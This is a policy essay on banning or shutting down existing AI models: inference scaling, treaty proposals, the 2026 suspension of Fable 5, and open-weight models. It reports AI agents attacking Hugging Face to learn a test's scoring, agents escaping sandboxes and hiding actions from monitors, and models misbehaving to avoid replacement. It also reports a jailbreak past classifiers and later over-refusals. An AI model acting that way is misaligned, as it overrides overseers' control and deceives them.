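Running a banned model can also be hidden among far more lawful activity than training one can. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI inference uses about four times as much computation as training. An inspector who finds a busy server would still have to learn which model it is running. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly considers broad control of computing more intrusive than monitoring for large training runs, because the authorities would have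 to know something about what the chips were doing.

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, but he judged none adequate against a technically strong state trying to evade the rules. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two.

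### The case for reaching existing models

A training ban assumes that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends, and they are not. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. A user can also put it inside agent software, which lets a model use tools, keep notes and work through a task in many steps. Ord gives a rule of thumb for the gain from extra inference, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

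effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a user spends 10,000 times the normal computation on a task. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP. That is well above the thresholds of both the EU AI Act and the Biden order, but the model's actual training compute would be below them. In a similar example from Ansari, heavy inference lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26.

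This would not take a large data centre. Using 10,000 times the normal computation on a 1,000-token answer from Large 4 would take about 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in two and a half minutes at the rate above, or perhaps several times longer in practice. Serving many customers this way would need far more chips. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times the computation, a developer can serve only 1 percent as many tasks at once. The operators who gained most from extra inference would be the easiest to notice, because they would be using it on many tasks at a time.

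Neither Ord's figure nor Ansari's comes from an experiment on such a model. Ord warns that many techniques plateau, after which more computation does not help, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. He also points out that developers are raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

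*Thomson* (2026) found a more modest gain when testing Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, with a method that combines four attempts at each question. The average score rose by 6.1 points, to 71.2. A further-trained version of the same model scored 71.9 with a single attempt, at about a quarter of the running cost. This does not refute Ord, because four attempts are far fewer than 10,000. But it suggests that further training is often the better way to improve an old model, and a training ban can limit further training.

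The argument from inference is also a poor reason for a parameter limit, because longer reasoning and agent software improve small models too. A limit of a trillion parameters would shut down Large 4 but let a model with 100 billion run with as much inference as its owner could afford, which might make the smaller model more capable than Large 4. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends that any measure of performance include inference. Ord thinks a threshold that included inference would be much harder to govern, because it would depend on how somebody uses a model, while existing thresholds single out dangerous models.

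Existing models can also help to make new ones. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) lists the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families among those that use distillation to train their smaller models, and describes a way to get a range of sizes from one distillation run. The usual compute limits would catch very little of this. For example, DeepSeek distilled a 32-billion-parameter model from R1 using 800,000 examples. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and the training made three passes through the data, it would have taken about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the level at which the MIRI agreement starts monitoring.

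Ord describes how a developer might repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started with a network that made quick guesses about good moves. It played 25,000 games against itself using a slower search that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and started again with the improved network. A laboratory could do something similar with a language model by letting it think at length and then training a successor to reach the same answers quickly. Ord thinks this could lead to explosive growth in capability. However, most work gives a weaker training signal than Go, which has a clear winner, or mathematics, which has checkable proofs.

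An operating ban would break this loop by stopping the teacher from running. A training ban could also address it by counting computation differently. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. The total for DeepSeek's small model would then include the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for R1, putting it over a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The rule works only if a regulator can prove which model generated the training examples.

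Running a model can do harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the attack that August in its *Brief independent investigation*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

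A ban on new training that started that month would not have prevented the incident, because the models already existed. An operating ban would have prevented it only if the models were above the limit, and OpenAI does not publish their sizes. The ban would also have had to cover developers' internal tests, which many lawmakers would want to exempt because developers use them to find dangerous abilities. The incident is good evidence for controls on inference but much weaker evidence for controls based on parameter count, since the harm also depended on agent software, a faulty barrier and the number of copies running at once.

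### The case for leaving existing models alone

Supporters of a training-only ban can reply that people can test existing models and so know far more about them than about future ones. This is persuasive for a model that millions of people have used for two years but much less so for one finished last week, and an exemption for "existing" models would cover both. A law could instead exempt only models that had been in public use for some minimum period.

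Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, but only if governments halt training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. Their case for leaving existing models alone therefore depends on when the agreement takes effect, and they wrote it with the models of 2025 in mind. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of a catastrophe in their sense, but it makes it harder to assume, in late 2026, that no existing model could cause one by running.

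Another reply is that people already rely on these models. How much this matters depends on the limit. At 500 million parameters, almost every chat model would disappear. At a trillion, many users could move to a smaller model and lose only a little quality. But the better the smaller models are, the less danger the shutdown removes. If a 100-billion-parameter model can do nearly everything Large 4 does, banning Large 4 would barely affect users, but it would also be mostly pointless.

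It is also true that a freeze on training already stops larger models from appearing, which is most of what the campaigners want. But existing models could still improve. The MIRI agreement therefore caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. For Large 4, that works out at about 340 billion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 3.4 × 10^11

This is under 2 percent of the assumed 20 trillion but slightly more text than GPT-3 was trained on. Large 4 could learn a lot from that much well-chosen text. A lower cap would narrow the gap without shutting down any models.

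Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason. Developers have released the weights of many models above 10^24 FLOP, and in the agreement's commentary they call it "not feasible" to prevent people from using them. This applies only to open-weight models, since a government could order the owner of a closed model to switch it off. But a treaty covering only closed models would penalize developers who had kept their weights secure, and not those who had released them.

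### Where the main proposals stand

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Yudkowsky found too timid in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It set no limit in parameters or FLOP, and GPT-4 could stay in service. The signatories wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoyed what it already had.

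The MIRI agreement is stricter about training but treats existing models in much the same way. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, owners would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The agreement would allow running existing models, with the stated aim of preserving access to current, safe applications.

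An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but would treat 30 days of silence from an agency as approval. Both versions are milder than Yudkowsky's 2023 demand to close the large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips would let a country that broke the agreement build superintelligence sooner. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing models.

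Aguirre's plan, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, prohibits both training and deploying AI above either of two compute caps. One cap limits the compute that goes into any output to 10^27 FLOP, counting the training of every model involved, and the other limits the speed of any AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was higher than the training compute of any system at the time, so that cap would not have shut down any existing system. The plan's first step is a pause on new training runs only. Regulators could later lower the caps, which would then apply to existing models because the plan doesn't exempt them.

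The speed cap is also very high. If 1,200 agents each ran a copy of Large 4 at 100 tokens per second, together they would use about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, less than 1/8,000 of the cap. A swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could probably operate lawfully under Aguirre's cap. He designed it to prevent runaway superintelligence, and relies on liability and safety rules for lesser dangers.

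Aguirre argues that his limits would not need intrusive surveillance, because a handful of companies make the chips and could build in meters that report how much computation each cluster does. This is plausible for his caps, which depend on the amount of computation, but it would not work for a parameter limit, because a meter that counts operations does not reveal the model's size.

Of these proposals, only the compute-cap treaty that Andrea Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil would clearly ban existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) summarises the treaty's main provision as a ban on developing AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. But Article II prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of such systems, by civilians or the military. It has no exemption for existing models and no transition period. Read literally, it would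 require a retroactive shutdown, ban future operation and make it illegal to keep the weights. GPT-4 was already well above the limit when the treaty appeared.

The drafters may not have intended this, since both the abstract and the article-by-article summary describe the moratorium as a limit on development. But they had at least considered stopping models already in service, because the emergency plans in Article IV include withdrawing access to a dangerous model. Article XI would let countries add their own rules based on parameter count.

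The table shows what Mistral could still do with Large 4, already trained using 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, if each of these texts took effect now. It also includes the unsigned treaty, with its 500-million-parameter limit, for comparison.

| Proposal | Could Mistral keep running Large 4? | Could Mistral train it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | yes | not during the pause, if Large 4 is more powerful than GPT-4 |
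| MIRI agreement | yes | up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval above 10^22 |
| Aguirre's caps | yes | up to 10^27 FLOP in total |
| Miotti and Wasil treaty | no, nor keep the weights | no |
| Unsigned treaty | no | no |

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti founded, takes a middle position. It proposes a national regulator that would license training above 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could order any model shut down, and could delete the systems of a developer who broke its rules on dangerous capabilities. An existing model could run until the regulator objected to it. Data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100 H100s, would need a licence, so a company running Large 4 on two servers would not need one.

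## How is a model held by its developer switched off?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can end public access within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 less than five hours after a government order arrived. But it kept the weights, and customers had Fable 5 back within three weeks. A ban on running the model would also have had to stop Anthropic's staff from using it, and a ban on possessing it would have required the company to find and delete every copy. Anyone with an account can check that public access has ended, but it is much harder to check that staff have stopped using a model or that every copy has been deleted.

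### Four end states

A model that is "switched off" can be in any of four states. If the developer suspends access, customers can no longer use the model, but the developer can still run it. If the developer stops all inference, nobody runs the model, but the weights stay on the developer's disks. If the developer seals the weights, it puts one encrypted copy under the control of a supervisor, such as a regulator, and erases the others. Finally, the developer can delete every copy of the weights.

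| End state | Who could still run the model? | How could it come back? | What could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access suspended | the developer | the developer restores access, within hours | that ordinary requests fail |
| All inference stopped | nobody, until the developer restarts it | the developer reloads the weights, within hours or days | very little without access to the developer's machines and records |
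| Weights sealed | nobody without the supervisor's consent | the supervisor releases the key | that the sealed copy is genuine and unopened, but not that it is the only one |
| Weights deleted | nobody | someone trains a similar model from scratch | that particular disks are blank, but not that no other copy exists |

The June order required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals. The unsigned treaty's ban on "deployment or use" would stop all inference. Stop AI wants models deleted, and the treaty by Miotti and Wasil would in effect require this because it bans possession.

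### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

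Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. The shutdown followed on Friday (all times are Eastern):

- At 1 p.m. the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was a minor one and left the models up.
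- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order, as it reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred every foreign national from both models, whether inside or outside the United States.
- At about 8:50 p.m. Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended access, if the timestamp in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is in UTC.
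- At about 9:26 p.m., on the same assumption, Amazon's cloud division AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has a copy.
- At 9:59 p.m. the programmer Simon Willison lost access. He had written a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, and the log in Willison (2026) shows a normal reply just before 9:58 and an error a minute later.

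Willison lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the order and about nine hours after the telephone call. Anthropic spent part of that time arguing with officials and preparing customers, so the technical work may have taken much less. Willison could still use Fable 5 an hour after the notice of its suspension, so the shutdown was not instantaneous, but it was fast for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Normal retirement takes far longer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives an end-of-life date no earlier than June 2027 and a winding-down period of at least six months.

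Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The order did not require it to cut off Americans, but under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner access inside the United States counts as an export. Under an operating ban, a developer would not need to check nationality, because the ban would apply to all users.

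Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A parameter limit might also rule out those other models, and a limit of 500 million parameters certainly would.

### What changed before the models returned

The government let a group of American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to the partner clouds soon after.

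In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that the model had become worse and refused basic questions in biology. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks.

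Anthropic did not report any change to the underlying model, so it probably restored the same weights it had withdrawn. The government accepted a repair to the software around the model. Such a repair would not satisfy a parameter limit, because adding a classifier does not make a model smaller, and the owner could only offer a different model.

The order did not take model size into account, and the ability that alarmed officials does not seem to depend on size either. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it shared Amazon's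 report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and one told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

The case is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even when it disagrees with the order. It is weaker evidence about a permanent ban, because Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and expected to reverse the suspension. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official suggested on the first day that the models might need to stay locked down for only a few weeks. A company that expected never to run its best model again would have more reason to go to court, delay or hide a copy.

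### Partner clouds and business customers

A developer often does not control every server that runs its model. AWS offered Fable 5 both through a platform that Anthropic operated, with AWS handling the billing, and through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service, which keeps customers' data inside AWS's infrastructure (AWS, 2026). For Bedrock, Anthropic had to ask AWS to act. Google and Microsoft also sold access to the model through their clouds.

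AWS complied at once, but Amazon had raised the alarm itself and had no reason to resist. A cloud company under another government might be less willing. If a shutdown order were addressed only to the developer, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's contracts with its partners. An operating ban would bind the cloud companies directly. The order would still need to cover what happens to the weights on partner clouds, since AWS announced that it was revoking access, which it could do while keeping every file.

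Besides the cloud providers, other companies resell access to the model or build it into their own products. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, among the products that lost Fable 5. Netlify, a web-hosting company, passes its customers' requests on to several AI companies. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify posted a notice at 4:25 on Saturday morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing. These companies did not need to do anything for the shutdown to work, because their requests stopped getting answers.

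Businesses that used the model needed to find out which of their systems depended on it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in The National Law Review, suggests that they check their internal tools, agents and sales platforms for anything that calls the model. This is hard because a program may ask for a model by an alias such as "latest", or switch automatically to a second model when the first fails. If a host still offered a banned model, an alias could also lead a company to use it unknowingly. The note recommends keeping records of when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. A regulator could use such records to check a developer's account of a shutdown.

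### Agents in the middle of a task

AWS advertised Fable 5 for work lasting several days without human intervention, so a shutdown will interrupt some agents mid-job. An agent's software sends a new request to the model at each step, and when the model stops responding, the agent gets no further instructions. The State of AI reports that running sessions began to fail on 12 June.

Turning off a model does not undo what the agent has already done. It may have moved half of a company's records to a new database, rented servers or scheduled a program to run every night. The agent's software may also switch to a less capable model and keep working. For a planned shutdown, the sensible order is to block new tasks, bring existing ones to a safe stopping point, cancel the agents' passwords and access keys, and then turn off the model. A 90-minute deadline leaves time for little of this preparation.

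If AI agents are the danger, the developer should first stop the model they run on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research systems in September 2026, and that OpenAI said the agents escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), moved between systems and reached the internet. An operator who chased escaped agents one by one might miss some, but stopping the model on the developer's servers halts decision-making in every agent that depends on it. This fails if an agent has copied the weights elsewhere or can use another model.

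### Internal use and OpenAI's pause

Companies also use their own models to write code, test safeguards and train later models, and the public sees none of this. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work, according to Axios. Anthropic announced that it had removed access for "all users" but did not say whether its American staff could still use the models, which the order would have allowed.

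Anthropic may have suspended access to the model without stopping all inference. It had to test its new classifier against Amazon's technique, and it described what Fable 5 may still reveal in the rare cases when a request gets through. It could hardly have learned this without running Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An operating ban would have made this repair work illegal unless it exempted safety tests. Such an exemption makes sense for a temporary suspension, when the aim is to fix the model. It is harder to justify in a permanent ban, and a developer could pass off a lot of ordinary work as testing.

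In September 2026 OpenAI stopped much of the internal use of its most capable models, apparently without taking any model away from customers, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It paused training, evaluation and any inference in which these models used tools. This pause was broader than the one that summer, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release.

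The September pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and what it called "internal inference". NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause to its end, which fits an incident on 20 September much better. Before restarting, the company cut its frontier training off from the internet, patched the flaws its test agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

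Those test agents were running a model during the pause. If it was one of the paused models, OpenAI had made an exception for safety work.

The pause was voluntary, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of it. The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If a developer's monitoring can miss that much, its own logs are not firm proof that a model has stayed off.

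### Backups and derivative models

Many copies of the weights remain after inference stops. Each group of servers that runs a model loads its own copy, and the company's storage systems hold others. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training, so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model and has the same number of parameters, so a deletion order that covered only the released version would leave the developer with a close substitute.

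Finding every copy is difficult because the files are small for a data centre. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 would fit on an ordinary portable drive. If the developer has encrypted all stored copies with the same key from the start, destroying the key makes them all useless, including any that nobody remembers. But the weights normally have to be decrypted to run the model, so an employee with enough access could have saved an unprotected copy at any time.

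It can be unclear whether a shutdown should extend to related models. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but left their predecessor, Mythos Preview, running for some of the roughly 200 organisations that had it. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would not get the access it had expected. Anthropic did not explain how it chose which organisations would have access.

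A parameter limit would work better here than an order naming particular products, because it would also cover Mythos Preview if that model was above the limit. If the law also covered smaller models distilled from the banned one, the regulator would need to secure the developer's training records before anyone had a reason to destroy or hide them.

### Sealing or deleting the weights

Before sealing a model, a regulator would need to confirm that it had received the right file. One way is to collect the model's answers to a few hundred questions while the public can still use it, then run the surrendered weights on the same questions and compare the results. The inspector would then compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The developer and the regulator could each keep part of the encryption key, so that neither could open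 the file alone. Later inspections would only need to recompute the hash and check that it matched.

None of this would prove that the developer had no other copy, but neither would deletion. An inspector can watch a company wipe or shred its disks without knowing whether it has hidden a copy elsewhere. Deletion is harder to reverse only if the developer is honest, because a hidden copy would make both measures equally easy to undo.

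Deletion would also conflict with Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped that preservation would make retirement less of a threat to them. It also mentioned users who value a particular model, researchers who want to study old ones and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. The policy allows Anthropic to suspend access, stop inference or seal the weights. Deletion required by law might not break the promise either, because the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

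The case for deletion is that somebody could steal a sealed model, or a later government could release it. A country that left a treaty could restart a sealed model within a day or so, instead of spending months training a replacement. This matters most if a training ban is also in force, since restarting the old model would then be the quickest way to have one above the limit again.

Sealing a model nevertheless seems a better first step than deleting it. A sealed copy would help inspectors recognise an illegal copy, even a slightly altered one, whereas a hash alone would identify only an exact copy. A developer would also have less reason to hide a copy if it might get the original back. If the limit turned out to be badly chosen, as a fixed number of parameters may well be, the regulator could return the model. The regulator could still delete the sealed copy if it later decided that keeping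 it was too dangerous.

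## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because the company and a few cloud partners held every working copy. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, because it published the weights in late July 2026 (The Standard, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). An order to Moonshot would not affect people who have already downloaded them. A government would have to act against the sites that host the weights, the cloud companies, the businesses that sell access, the owners of large servers, or anyone who keeps a copy. Together these measures could probably end most commercial use of a trillion-parameter model within one country. They would do little about private copies, which would be very numerous under a limit of 500 million parameters.

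### Why nobody can recall a download

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, even on a computer with no internet connection. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gives a one-line command that starts its V4 Pro model on the user's own machine. A developer usually has no list of who holds copies of its model, and could not switch the copies off if it had one.

Nobody knows how many copies exist, but the models have been downloaded many times. Tech for Dev's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a third-party tracker, showed 5.8 million downloads of V4 Pro in late May 2026. In March 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* showed about 340,000 downloads across four versions of Kimi K2, the company's trillion-parameter family from 2025. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, have passed one billion, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

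Download counts don't show how many copies of a model exist. Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, counts requests for certain files, so one company's servers can add to the total many times, while copies that people pass to each other don't add to it. But even if only one in a thousand downloads of V4 Pro left a complete copy, there would be 5,800 copies.

### What happened when people withdrew published files

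In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a pistol that anyone could make on a 3D printer. Within days, the US State Department told the group to take them down. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites went on offering them.

Copies of an AI model can keep circulating after its developer tries to withdraw it. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, and about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to sites with copies, but the weights kept circulating. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, whose largest version had 141 billion parameters, and withdrew it almost at once because they had missed a required safety test. Other users had already copied it, and they reposted it on Hugging Face.

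These cases are evidence that takedowns fail to remove a file, but nobody seems to have counted how many copies survived in any of them. Keeping the files was also not a crime, and a ban with penalties might have persuaded many people to delete theirs.

Today's largest models have much bigger files, which slows copying a little. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in under three and a half hours.

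### How the limit changes who has to obey

The table shows roughly what it takes to run models of different sizes. The parameter counts for the two named models come from Ollama's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Total parameters | Size of the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at the 500-million limit | 500 million | 1 GB at two bytes per parameter | a phone |
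| One at a 70-billion limit | 70 billion | 35 GB at four bits per parameter | a desktop computer with two good graphics cards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 800 GB at four bits | a server with eight 180-gigabyte chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 1.5 TB as published | a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips |

A server for Kimi K3 costs several hundred thousand dollars, so most users would rent one or pay somebody else to run the model. A regulator enforcing a trillion-parameter limit would therefore deal mainly with companies. But hobbyists have run compressed copies of a model this large, Kimi K2, on two Apple desktop computers that each have 512 gigabytes of memory and cost around $10,000. The answers come slowly, but fast enough for one patient user.

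A limit of 70 billion parameters would apply to people with gaming computers, and a limit of 500 million would apply to anyone with a recent phone. Enforcing the lower limit thoroughly would mean searching personal devices, which hardly any government could do and few people would accept.

A high limit also leaves legal substitutes for the banned models. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports the company's claim that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If the claim is true, a business could obey a trillion-parameter limit with almost no loss of performance.

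### Hosting sites

Hugging Face could delete every model above the limit within days. It already displays the parameter count of most models, so a simple filter would find them, including copies that were renamed or converted to another format. For example, the user teamblobfish converted DeepSeek's V4 Pro for programs that run on personal computers and uploaded it as *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-GGUF*.

Removing the models from American hosting sites would stop casual users from getting them and inconvenience businesses that often set up new servers. It would not affect existing copies, file-sharing networks or foreign sites. *DSV4 p*, a user's repost of DeepSeek's description of its V4 models, links to the weights on both Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope. An American order would be unlikely to remove them from ModelScope.

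### Cloud companies and businesses that sell access

Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. So a government can regulate cloud companies abroad, at least when they use American chips, and can apply a new rule to existing customers.

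That rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing it buys, whereas an operating ban would depend on which model the customer runs, even on a single rented server. Customers may also rent computing power elsewhere. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to do so in Europe.

Businesses that run a model and sell access to it are the easiest to find, because they advertise. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls them managed inference providers. One of them, Featherless, announced Kimi K3 with the line "See why Washington DC is scared of this model". A regulator could order such a company to stop, much as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to, and its customers would lose the model immediately. Many people use open-weight models without ever downloading the weights. V4 Pro has 101,500 downloads on Ollama, a program best known for running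 models at home, but the version counted there runs in the cloud.

Foreign providers could still sell access over the internet, and a company with its own servers could run the model in-house. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that deterring the big cloud companies from offering Chinese models would "just drive startups to sketchier providers" (The Decoder, *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*).

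### Chip owners and private copies

A government could require owners of large AI servers to register them and declare what they run. This would cover universities, banks and companies that keep their own hardware, which the measures against cloud providers miss. With a limit of a trillion parameters, it might work fairly well, since few people own an eight-chip server. It would miss hobbyists' desktops, so under a low limit it would miss nearly everyone running a banned model. PauseAI raised a related problem with training bans, writing that governments should consider limiting hardware improvements if consumer hardware became good enough to train a superintelligence.

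The remaining option is to ban possession of the weights. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the file was on a disk, not that somebody had run the model. Most companies would delete their copies, particularly if the law gave them a few months to do so without penalty. People who kept a copy on an unplugged drive would be caught only if somebody reported them or the police found the drive while looking for something else.

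Laws against child abuse images work similarly. These laws have not eliminated the images, but they keep them off lawful sites and let the police act when they find any. PauseAI has suggested using the methods that enforce bans on "illegal pornographic media" to prevent the publication of certain AI algorithms. Weights are a harder case in one respect, because many of those who hold them today are businesses and researchers who don't want to harm anyone.

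No American government has gone that far. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned the import of Chinese AI technology, and critics read it as making downloads of DeepSeek models a crime. The bill did not pass.

### How long a government has to act

A release is so hard to undo that the useful time to act is before it. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, which gives governments some warning. The research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many benchmarks, the gap averaged eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

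Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. CAISI, which evaluates models for the US government, placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May, and in July it judged another open model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model from about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. With a lag of four to eight months, a downloadable model as capable as Fable 5 would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. The three-week suspension of Fable 5 equals about a sixth of the four-month estimate.

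Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at four bits each, so even a limit of 70 billion would not cover these models.

### American policy since 2024, and China's draft

The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered restrictions on open weights in a 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence at the time either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. Possible actions included banning publication, allowing access only through hosted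 services, and ordering platforms to remove restricted weights. The agency said that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, and that the effectiveness of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries' cooperation.

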